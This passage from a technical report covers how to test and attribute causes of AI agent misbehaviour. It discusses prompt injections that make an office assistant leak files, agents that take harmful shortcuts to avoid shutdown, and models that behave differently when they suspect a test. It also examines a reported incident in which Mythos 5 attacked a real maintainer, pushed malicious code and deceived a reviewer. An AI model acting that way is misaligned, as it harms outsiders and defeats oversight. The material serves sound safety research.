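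In another 780 tests, which inserted two faults at once using three different pairings, 81.0% of the runs failed, more than with either fault alone. The 81.0% is not comparable with the 35.7%, which averages over all 15 kinds of fault, including several that are almost harmless and may not be in any of the pairs.

Even when the same faults are also tested singly, a higher failure rate for the pair doesn't establish that they interact. Two unrelated faults that each break 56% of runs would together break 81%, because a run succeeds only if neither fault breaks it. To detect an interaction, the tester needs to predict how often the pair would break runs if the faults didn't interact. If one fault breaks 50% of runs and the other 40%, the prediction is 70% assuming they act independently, but 90% assuming their effects add. A measured rate of 80% would then mean that the faults reinforce each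 other by the first standard and weaken each other by the second, so the tester should choose the standard beforehand and report it.

Many of these faults also altered the agent's own actions, such as its tool calls and edits, rather than its surroundings. The result is therefore good evidence that faults accumulate, but much weaker evidence of how often environmental changes combine the way the hidden instruction and the broken permission check do.

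### When an effect changes direction

An interaction between changes can be strong enough to make a harmful change protective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put agents in dilemmas where they could either follow the rules or take a harmful shortcut to serve their employer or avoid being shut down. The study ran two sets of tests on the same Qwen model, each changing one factor at a time from a different baseline. In the strict baseline, the simulated environment refused harmful tool calls, while in the permissive one it gave a severe warning but let them go through.

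| Change from the baseline | Strict baseline (79.7% misaligned) | Permissive baseline (70.3% misaligned) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to maximize overall welfare | −22.9 points | +28.4 points |
| Told to be loyal, reliable and obedient | −9.8 | +22.6 |
| Low stakes instead of high | −11.3 | +17.9 |
| Told to follow the rules strictly | −7.8 | −4.7 |
| Goal implied instead of stated | −18.0 | −26.1 |
| Told that the agent is liable | −16.9 | −12.7 |
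| Told that the user is liable | +8.5 | +6.6 |

Three of the seven effects change direction between the strict and permissive environments. A developer who tested only the strict environment might add the instruction to maximize overall welfare as a safety measure, but in the permissive environment that instruction raised misalignment to 98.7%. The paper suggests that weighing costs and benefits favors compliance when violations don't work but helps justify violations that do.

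That explanation is plausible, but something else may have differed between the two sets of tests. Each set also included runs at the other's feedback level, so two conditions appear in both sets with the same nominal settings. Misalignment under strict feedback was 79.7% in one set and 64.1% in the other. Under permissive feedback it was 90.8% and 70.3%. Because of these gaps of about 16 and 21 points, the reversals can't safely be attributed to feedback alone.

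A small factorial experiment would answer the question for any one of these factors. For the instruction about welfare, it needs four conditions, with and without the instruction under both strict and permissive feedback. The experiment would use the same scenarios in every condition and alternate runs among the four.

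## Asking a language model to read the transcript

Every method so far reruns the agent, often dozens of times. Asking a language model to read the failed run's transcript and identify what went wrong takes much less compute. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Judges are useful for several parts of an investigation, but they often miss the true fault in tests where the experimenters know it. Even a very good judge can't answer some questions about causes, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer.

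### How a judge works

Most judges use one of three procedures from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole transcript and names the step where the decisive error occurred. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks that error has occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the run contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

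For a run of 30 steps, reading all at once takes one call to the judge, binary search takes about five, and reading step by step takes up to 30. A step-by-step judge rereads everything so far at each call, which can add up to 465 steps' worth of text, compared with 30 for all at once and about 60 for binary search. An all-at-once judge may miss a detail in a long transcript, while a step-by-step judge has to decide about each step before seeing its consequences. Binary search works poorly when an error shows only if one compares steps from different halves.

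None of these procedures tests the judge's answer. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive step, meaning one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Checking whether a step is decisive would require replaying the run with that step corrected, but the judge only reasons about how the replay would have gone.

Asking a model to read the transcript is attractive mainly because it is cheap. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-v4-pro to diagnose 275 runs. Giving it a one-line summary of each step cost $1.91, less than a cent per run. The full transcripts cost $16.45 and gave about the same accuracy. By comparison, the plan of eight runs per condition for the random office assistant needs 48 runs. At 15 model calls per run, that is 720 calls, and someone has to reset the mailbox and the files each time. The model reading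 the transcript also doesn't need a working copy of the environment, so it can read the logs of an incident that nobody can repeat.

### Whether the agent misbehaved, and what caused it

Testers use judges for two different jobs. One is to score the outcome by deciding whether the agent did something wrong. The transcript can contain everything needed for that decision, and judges can score far more transcripts than people could. AISI's study of twelve factors, for example, used a judge to score more than 600,000 samples.

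The judge still needs the part of the record that shows the misbehavior. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test in which each faulty run is a copy of a clean run with one edit. One of the judges received only the user's request and the agent's final reply. In 151 pairs, the edit left the reply unchanged, and this judge always gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and explanation because its input was identical. A judge scoring the office assistant therefore needs the outgoing mail, because the assistant's final reply may say only that it has processed the invoices.

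The other job is to identify what caused the misbehavior. That depends on what the agent would have done in a different environment, and the transcript only shows what it did in this one. A judge can reliably detect that a confidential file left the company and still be wrong about why. AgentCheck's judge agreed closely with people on the first job, but that isn't evidence that it can do the second.

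### Naming the faulty step

Most tests of the second job test step attribution. Who&When contains 184 failed runs, in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Automatically designed teams produced 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, and hand-crafted teams produced the other 58, which average 29. In the original study, the best of the three procedures named the right step about 14% of the time, which is not far above guessing. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random picks were right in 11.9% of the 126 shorter runs.

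Accuracy has improved a lot since then. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the three procedures with GPT-4o, an older model, and compared them with their own method, SOAP. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reports results for much newer models.

| Method | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs |
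|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| SOAP, reading the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best newer model, simply prompted | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The last two rows are too close to rank, since they come from different parts of a small benchmark. The 39.3% is 11 of 28 runs, with a 95% interval from 24% to 58%. Models are much better at naming the right agent than the right step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs and the right step in 36%.

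One reason for the errors is that later symptoms often look worse than the original mistake. In a run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, a web-browsing agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and made several failed attempts to recover. Someone looking for the most obviously bad step would choose one of those attempts. SOAP measures how poorly each step fits the patterns that ordinary steps share in a model's internal states, rather than asking a model for its opinion. It then passes part of a suspicious step's score back to the earlier steps which that step drew on. The method needs step labels only to choose its settings. With Qwen3.5-9B, it beat every competing method on four of five test sets. On the fifth, a prompted judge scored 28.3% and SOAP scored 23.2%.

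*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also works from internal states but is trained on labeled examples, with 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. It uses how far each step departs from the average successful run. On Who&When, it beat the strongest competitor by 5.65 percentage points on the shorter runs and 9.19 on the longer ones, and it had the highest accuracy on three other benchmarks.

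The mechanistic study offers a possible explanation for why internal states help. It trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the activations of a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when asked. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%. So a small model can carry information about the error that its answer doesn't reflect. It's unclear how far this applies to large models. The study could not probe closed models, and the best of these, when simply asked, did better than any probe on a small model.

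*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the poor results largely to benchmarks that accept only one explanation for a failure, when there are often several reasonable ones. This criticism is fair. Ma and colleagues found several edits that could each rescue the same run, and it would be odd to mark a judge wrong for naming one of them. The criticism is weaker when an experimenter has planted a single fault and knows what it is.

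Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that a judge could say which change caused the office assistant's leak.

### When the benchmark gives the answer away

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by planting the errors themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject one error there, and let the agents continue. They collected 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 benchmarks. According to the dataset card, each label records which agent made the error, at which step, and which of 17 kinds it was. All 17 are mistakes by the agents, such as faulty reasoning or a badly chosen tool argument, rather than problems in the environment, such as a broken tool or a planted instruction. The benchmark therefore tests environmental causes at best indirectly.

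Planted errors can also leave marks unrelated to the mistake itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 Who&When Pro runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about moving household objects. Recognizing the mistake itself often requires comparing steps, as in one run where the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. Yet a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs by looking at each step alone, without knowing the task. The same kind of classifier was right 95.2% of the time in 3,276 runs by another agent system.

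ALFAgent's runs also reveal the error's location in a second way. The experimenters injected the error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the released runs contain no reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time without reading the text.

Xu and Gao then checked whether judges rely on these cues. Without special training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 58.8%, 57.2% and 56.3%. When Xu and Gao continued the reasoning plausibly past the error, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Rewording the faulty step made almost no difference to either. These judges therefore don't seem to have relied on the cues, although their accuracy is low compared with the 100% a classifier can reach.

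Judges trained on the benchmark's own labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but the added reasoning lowered the smaller model's score by about 98 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. Most of that loss came from moving the cue, since the same text lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points before training. These judges look far better than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark as released, but a developer who used them on real failures would probably get much worse diagnoses.

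The same problem can affect the choice between judges. AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, mixes 108 injected errors with 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees only the current step's words each located 50.3% of the errors. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. A different mix would have put one of them ahead. Some of the contrast may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other tasks.

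A judge trained on planted errors can also work on natural failures. Zhang and colleagues trained their judge, AgenTracer-8B, on labels from replays and injected faults, and it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, so marks left by an injection can't explain the result. A tester who trains or selects a judge on injected changes should also try it on failures that nobody planted.

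### Finding a known environmental fault

AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, is closer to perturbation attribution because its faults are in the environment. It uses five applications in which several agents work together, for example to write a book or query a database. Interceptors between the agents and their tools introduce one of ten faults. Each application has five inputs, and each input runs once under each fault and once without any, which gives 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones. The experimenters compare every faulty run with its clean counterpart to check that the fault took effect, and remove all markers of the injection before a judge sees the run.

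The judge receives one run and ranks ten possible faults plus "no fault". DeepSeek-v4-pro put the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, and four smaller Qwen models did so in 13.6% to 19.2%. Random guessing would score 9%. DeepSeek named the right component in 31% of the runs where the fault had a location, and both the component and the fault in 22%.

The average hides large differences between faults. The table shows how many times out of 25 the judge's first three choices included the right fault.

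| Injected fault | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 | 25 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 | 20 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | 11 | 9 |
| Another agent responds 15 seconds late | 7 | 13 |
| Agent has to repeat the same tool call | 2 | 6 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 | 5 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 | 3 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | 0 | 1 |
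| Tool response has altered content | 4 | 5 |
| Guardrail approves a request it should block | 1 | 1 |
| None (judge recognizes a clean run) | 22 | 24 |

Both judges almost always noticed an explicit error message. On the other eight faults, DeepSeek had the right answer among its first three choices in only 19% of runs, which is worse than the 27% expected from three random picks out of eleven. Some of these faults were visible. For example, a repeated call appears at least three times with identical input, and the summaries included a count of repetitions, but DeepSeek identified this fault in only 2 of 25 runs. Other faults are hard to see because they leave little evidence, such as when a guardrail wrongly records a pass and the record looks the same as a correct approval.

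Giving the judge the clean run for comparison helped it identify some faults. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the share of cases with the correct answer among the first three choices by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools, since size and duration are easy to compare. It didn't help with guardrail failures, because the guardrail recorded a pass in the clean run too, and it made altered tool responses slightly harder to identify. Overall, the gain was 10.7 points for Qwen3-14B and less than 5 for two smaller models. The office assistant's clean run would also help little, because it contains no normal answer from the permission tool to compare with the timeout.

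These results suggest that a judge would blame B over C. B, the timeout, leaves an error in the record, whereas C, the outdated policy, looks like an ordinary document. Yet B and C play exactly the same role in the leak, and a company that trusted the judge might repair only the permission tool.

AgentChaosBench is harder than the tester's problem because its judge must discover the fault, whereas the tester switched on the five changes and can give the judge the list. It is easier because each faulty run has only one fault, and the label records that the fault was present, not that it changed what the agents did. In the office assistant's run, all five changes are present, and the difficulty is identifying which of them affected what the assistant did.

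In VERSE, Wang and colleagues had a language model read long runs by coding agents, each with one injected fault. The model named the faulty step or a neighboring one 57.3% of the time. The median failed run in their replay study had 129 steps, so a random pick would do this only about 2% of the time. Reading the transcript clearly helped, but the model would still have sent a developer to the wrong place in more than four cases out of ten.

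### Several faults at once

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge blame more than one component. Its benchmark, BLAME, has two simulated systems, one for robot-assisted walking therapy for children and one for financial trading with twelve agents. The injected faults can be in an agent, a piece of hardware or a person's actions, and some therapy sessions contain several at once. The judge answers yes or no for each component, which is also the natural format for the office assistant's five changes.

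Their protocol replaces the outside judge with the agents that did the work. Each agent reviews the run from its own point of view and then votes privately. The protocol beat a single judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to settle on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other didn't recover the lost accuracy. Each comparison covers a whole benchmark, so the results don't separate single faults from combined ones.

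A tester who wants opinions from several judges should collect them separately. Combining separate opinions can cancel out errors that differ from judge to judge, but it can't supply evidence missing from the transcript the judges all read.

The scoring method matters more when several changes can be responsible. Suppose the correct answer for the office assistant is A, B and C. The common F1 score combines the share of named changes that are correct with the share of correct changes that the judge names. A judge that names all five changes gets an F1 of 0.75, while one that names only A gets 0.50. Naming all five scores higher, although it gives the tester no information. Xu and Gao found a similar problem with Aegis, a benchmark where the answer is a set of faulty agents. On a version of F1, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, but GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set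 in 20.7% of cases, against 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Why reading can't settle the cause

Better judges will presumably find more of the faults that leave evidence, but something can still appear in a transcript without having had any effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention MAST, a catalog of failures in agent teams, which reports that verification failures are common even in successful runs. Finding one in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

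Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how easily a large collection of transcripts can mislead. They used ActBench, a safety benchmark with 24,000 runs in which agents face attacks, to test whether harmful content does more damage when it arrives in a response from an online service than through local files and similar routes. The content arrived in a service response in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs with a successful attack, but 84.6% of the benchmark's classified tasks deliver it that way, so the high share is not strong evidence against service responses. After adjusting for the type of behavior and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are compatible with service responses cutting the odds of a successful attack by more than a third, doubling them, or having no effect.

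The measurement was also uneven. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify when the agent first encountered the harmful content in 96.65% of cases involving service responses, but in only 69.31% of the others, just below their 70% minimum. They therefore draw no conclusion about which route is more dangerous. Similarly, a tester who includes the long email thread in nine out of ten runs and finds it in nine out of ten leaks can't conclude from this that the thread causes leaks.

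Reading a single transcript has the opposite danger: a judge may accept an explanation because it is plausible, such as the note about the logs in the office assistant's run. The agent's stated reasons can also mislead. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model said it believed its targets were simulated, and a judge would have had good reason to blame that belief. But telling the model partway through the run that the targets were real didn't stop the attack.

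Overdetermination is worse, because the run never produced the missing evidence. With B and C both present, the transcript can't show what the agent would have done if the permission tool had worked. Suppose we know only that the clean run is safe and that the run with all five changes leaks. Even if we assume that adding a change never stops a leak, 7,579 rules fit those two results. The transcript eliminates some of them, for example by showing that the agent never opened a certain document. But it can't distinguish A ∧ (B ∨ C) from A ∧ B ∧ C if the agent read the same things and acted the same way under both.

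Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β measure how far the existing evidence overlaps under the two causes. It is 0 if the evidence reveals the cause and 1 if the evidence would be equally likely either way. If further analysis only goes over the same evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

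λ(1 − λ)β².

This holds no matter how many times a judge rereads the transcript. A more capable judge uses the evidence better, but it can't get below the limit.

Replays can reduce the chance of error because each one adds evidence. If the results of every replay have an overlap of at most ρ, the smallest achievable error after *n* replays is at most ½βρⁿ. Suppose the transcript of the random office assistant gives no hint whether A mattered, so β is 1, and both possibilities are equally likely. Rereading the transcript leaves a 50% chance of being wrong. If the tester removes A, the assistant leaks in 5% of replays if A mattered and 80% if it didn't. The overlap is √(0.05 × 0.80) + √(0.95 × 0.20), or about 0.64, so after five replays the chance of error is at most about 5%.

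### Where a judge is worth using

A judge's guess can be valuable if someone tests it. For example, the order of the list affects how many runs delta debugging takes, so a judge could put the most suspicious changes first. A bad order would usually only make the search longer, because the algorithm tests every set before accepting it. The tester should still look for other minimal sets, or the report will reflect the judge's ranking of B above C.

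Wang and colleagues found some evidence that guesses and tests work well together. They had a language model improve a coding agent's prompts and tools over six rounds, starting from an agent that solved 34.0% of the test tasks. With a fixed improvement procedure that only read transcripts, the agent reached 39.2%, so reading alone helped. When the model could also rewrite its own procedure but still couldn't test an edit before submitting it, none of its versions beat the original agent on the validation tasks. Once it could try an edit on a training task first, the agent reached 41.1% on the test tasks. They did only one improvement run per setting, so the exact ranking may not replicate.

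Replays can in turn make the transcript easier for the judge, or a person, to read. VERSE repeatedly reruns parts of a failed run and keeps only the steps needed to reproduce the error, which cut the median run from 129 steps to 8.

A judge can be the right tool for questions about the transcript itself. It can check whether the agent opened the invoice, whether it noticed that the permission tool had failed, and whether it sent the file before or after reading a second hidden instruction. The answer to that last question can decide cases of preemption. The tester should ask the judge to cite the relevant steps, so that a person or a simple search of the log can confirm the answer.

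Asking a judge may also be the only method available. If an agent has leaked a file from a live company system, nobody can restore the mailbox to its earlier state, and the provider may have replaced the model. The judge's account is then a hypothesis, and it helps to let the judge decline to give one. *AECG* (2026), a system that learns from the failures of agent teams, has two judges examine each failure independently and allows either to abstain. It uses their answers to decide whether a failure should count against a stored skill, but does not treat them as true causal labels.

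A judge's verdicts can count as causal evidence under Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, provided that someone has checked the judge against replays. For the office assistant, the tester could take 100 leaks, ask the judge whether removing the hidden instruction would have prevented each one, and then replay each one without the instruction to check. If the judge is right 80 times, its accuracy is probably between 71% and 87%. The test cases need to resemble those the judge will assess later, including leaks with more than one sufficient cause, because a judge that does well on single faults may do badly on those.

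Such a check lets the tester correct totals. Suppose the replays show that the judge blames the hidden instruction in 90% of leaks that depended on it and in 20% of leaks that didn't. If the judge then blames the instruction in 60% of a new batch of leaks, the true share that depended on it is about (60 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 57%. Individual verdicts remain much less certain. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek a second time on AgentChaosBench, its overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but its first choice changed in 48% of the runs.

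## What else an edit to the environment alters

Unlike a transcript, a replay shows what the agent does when a change is removed, but it doesn't show which part of the change mattered. Suppose the tester removes the hidden instruction from the invoice and the leak rate falls from 80% to 5%. The instruction was also the longest paragraph in the invoice, the only one written as a command, and the only place where the agent could find the outside address. The edit removed all of these features at once. Aditya and Gerson found careful edits to the prompt or environment by far their best way to test explanations of a model's behavior, but they warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed.

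This matters only when the tester offers a reason why deleting such paragraphs stops the leak, not when the company just wants to know whether it does. Different reasons lead to different predictions. An agent that obeys commands in documents is dangerous around any document an outsider can write, while one that sends files to whatever address it has just read needs a different fix.

Some side effects are harder to see than a difference in length or tone. Removing an environmental change can make the scene more realistic, alter the task's apparent purpose, or affect whether the agent thinks it is being tested.

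### Separating the meanings of one note

Testers plant notes like D, which says that nobody will review the logs this week, to learn whether an agent behaves worse when nobody is watching. But the note also makes the scene look staged, because few companies would tell this to the software that processes their invoices. Removing D therefore changes how much oversight the agent expects and also makes the scene look less staged.

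These effects can cancel. Suppose a different assistant leaks 15 percentage points more often when it expects no review, and 15 points less often when the scene looks staged. The tester can separate the effects with four versions of the test, in which the agent learns about log reviews either from a conspicuous note or from a dull settings page that it has to read anyway:

| Where the agent learns about reviews | Logs reviewed as usual | Logs not reviewed |
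|---|---|---|
| Settings page | 60% | 75% |
| Conspicuous note | 45% | 60% |

The original test is the bottom right cell. If the assistant assumes the usual review when it is told nothing about it, removing the note moves it to the top left cell, and the leak rate stays at 60%. A tester who ran only that comparison would conclude that D has no effect, although expected oversight affects this assistant's behavior considerably. For the office assistant in the main example, the leak rate would be 80% in all four cells, because nothing about D affects it.

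The two cells in the bottom row make the best comparison. Their notes have the same length, position and subject, and differ only on whether anyone will look at the logs. The tester should run this comparison with A, the hidden instruction, switched on. Aditya and Gerson distinguish factors that give a model a reason to act from factors that only make it more willing to act on a reason it already has. D could only be the second kind, so testing it without the hidden instruction would reveal little.

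A similar approach works for A. The equally long paragraph about delivery times suggested earlier keeps the length constant but also removes the commanding tone and the address. A second replacement could command the agent to send a confirmation of receipt to the same outside address. If the confidential file stays inside the company with this version too, neither a command nor an outside address is enough to cause the leak, so the request for the file must matter.

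The tester also needs several wordings of each change, because one phrase can have an effect that other phrases with the same meaning don't. Suppose the tester writes five versions of D, pairs each with a neutral note, and runs each of the ten notes 200 times. The five versions raise the leak rate by 30, 3, 2, 1 and −1 percentage points, an average of 7. The tester wants to know about notes of this kind in general and has sampled only five, so each wording should count as one observation. This gives a 95% interval from about −9 to 23 points. Pooling all 2,000 runs, with overall leak rates of 47% for D and 40% for the neutral notes, would instead give about 3 to 11 points and make D seem to matter. A sensible next step is to find out what is different about the first wording.

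The tester can check these results by also making edits that should have no effect, such as changing the supplier's name or swapping two harmless paragraphs. If these edits move the leak rate by 10 points, a 10-point change from removing D is little evidence that D caused the leaks. The agent may be sensitive to small changes in its input, or the editing process may be making unintended changes.

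### Whether the agent thinks it is being tested

Evaluation awareness needs to be measured separately, because almost any edit can affect it. Aditya and Gerson distinguish it from simulation awareness, in which a model notices that its surroundings seem artificial but doesn't infer what the test is for. They consider simulation awareness less of a threat to the results, since a model that doesn't know what is being measured has no clear way to game the test.

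An edit that makes a scene look artificial could make a model's behavior either worse or better. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, so a test could overestimate how often it would misbehave in real use. But a model that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave better, and the test will then underestimate the danger.

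The simplest measurement is to count the runs in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning, but this can miss a lot. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified this purpose in 45%. Some suspicion may never appear in text. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal workings detected unwritten suspicion of being tested in about 29% of behavioral test transcripts from Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

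Asking afterwards has the opposite weakness, because the question may suggest that there was something to notice. An open-ended question is safer than "Was this a test?", and asking it in a copy of the run keeps it from influencing what the agent does next. The tester can also ask it after some ordinary tasks to see how often the agent wrongly claims to have been tested.

Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test can create an effect where none exists. Suppose an assistant is cautious in half of its runs, when it never leaks, and careless in the other half, when it leaks 80% of the time. D doesn't change any of this, so the leak rate is 40% with or without it. But when D is present, the agent remarks in every cautious run that the note looks like a test. Discarding those runs leaves only careless ones in the arm with D, so the leak rate there rises to 80%, while in the other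 arm it stays at 40%. Aditya and Gerson excluded such runs from their funding-email experiment, though there were too few to bias the results much.

A better practice is to report the leak rate over all runs and the awareness rate in each arm. If removing D lowers awareness from 40% to 5%, the tester knows the arms differ in more than oversight, and can rewrite the notes until awareness is similar in both.

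### Rebuilding the July 2026 incident

The investigation of Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July 2026 is the fullest attempt to handle these problems in a real case. AISI had run its cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

Besides the open internet access and disabled filters, other features of the environment may have contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the task description put the intended solution off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it received the faulty description. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the attacks on outsiders,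 because the attacks also occurred in runs with the necessary instructions.

In October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues published a test of another possible cause, Mythos 5's stated view that its targets were simulated. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary that ended just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second model without internet access supplied the tool responses, using information from the original transcripts where possible.

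The unedited summary was misleading because it called real people "personas". The investigators replaced such words with neutral ones in every arm, so the words couldn't explain differences between the arms. They then added between 0 and 16 randomly chosen clarifications, in steps of two, and ran each model 25 times at each level. Separately, they asked the models direct questions about the same situation.

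With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate stayed the same as the number of clarifications rose. With all 16, it attacked in 25 of 25 runs, so the true rate is probably at least 87%. The misleading words were absent from every arm, so they can't have been necessary for the attacks. The clarifications may have slightly weakened the tendency to attack, but a small effect is hard to see when the rate is so close to 100%.

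The clarifications combined several kinds of information. Some indicated that the maintainer was real, and others that the maintainer was not a permitted target or that the attack wouldn't help solve the challenge. The attacks continued, which makes the result stronger, because facts about harm, permission and usefulness were not enough to stop them even in combination. If the attacks had stopped, it would have been hard to tell which information was responsible.

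The drop to 3 attacks in 25 runs with the DO NOT ATTACK section (an interval from 4% to 30%) is harder to interpret. The section repeated that the maintainer was a real outsider and outside the exercise's scope, but it also prohibited attacks and told the model to undo its earlier actions. The clarifications had already covered both points about the maintainer, so the reduction probably came from the two orders or from the emphasis. Separate arms with each order and a plainer heading would show which was responsible.

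The edits' location may matter too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that scope rules usually come from the user or the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run), and a model might give them more weight there than in a summary of its own work. The edits also came late. In XenoSpectrum's account of the investigations, recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

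### What the claims about simulation were worth

Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack continued, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence it encountered didn't justify this change. Another model, which assessed only the tool calls and their results, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six and evidence for a link in one. So the model's claims that its targets were simulated may have been partly a result of the attack.

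The investigators also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but the file is just as likely to be there if a human developer uses such an assistant. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, and none of the clearly bad arguments were for the maintainer being real. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning its conclusions depended partly on whether they let it finish the task in a way that seemed acceptable.

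The list of bad arguments is weaker support for this than it seems. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments would tend to be for the wrong answer anyway, and a model that gives the wrong answer more often has more opportunities to defend it badly. The growing number of claims during the attack is better evidence, because the model became more confident of the convenient answer without learning anything that supported it. A direct test would keep the evidence about the maintainer fixed and vary whether attacking the maintainer would help with the task. If the model's answers changed with the usefulness of the attack, they would be hard to explain as honest mistakes.

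Another complication is that everything in the rebuilt version was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this when describing an experiment that let models investigate the maintainer before answering. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while other models did in most runs, but it isn't clear what a reasonable investigator should have concluded from simulated results. In the main rebuild, Mythos 5 rarely considered whether its tool results were simulated (9% of runs), so poor realism probably doesn't explain its behavior there.

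The results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. When they asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had answered yes. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behavior. The finding about Mythos 5 holds under both wordings, but the broader claim about other models is less certain.

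Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehavior as important evidence even if the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since such claims also appear during real work. They cite an OpenAI report that found these claims in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. Sometimes the mistaken claim comes from the testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems.

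### Anthropic's assessment, and why newer models attacked less

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as the AISI investigators' analysis, covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations. Anthropic calls the conduct in the most serious run "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, when a reviewer objected to the model's malicious code in that run, the model defended it as an honest mistake, pretended to correct it, and tried to add it again. Anthropic judged the case about as serious as one it had disclosed in September, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public index. The model strayed slightly less from its task this time, because it tried permitted methods first.

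The two organizations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their comparisons and that newer models attacked far less. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent findings would be, because the organizations studied the same transcripts and discussed their results while they worked. METR, an outside evaluation organization, is to conduct an independent review.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. The table shows the results of Järviniemi and colleagues for 100 simulated scenarios. An attack in these scenarios meant trying to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party.

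| Model | Runs with an attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
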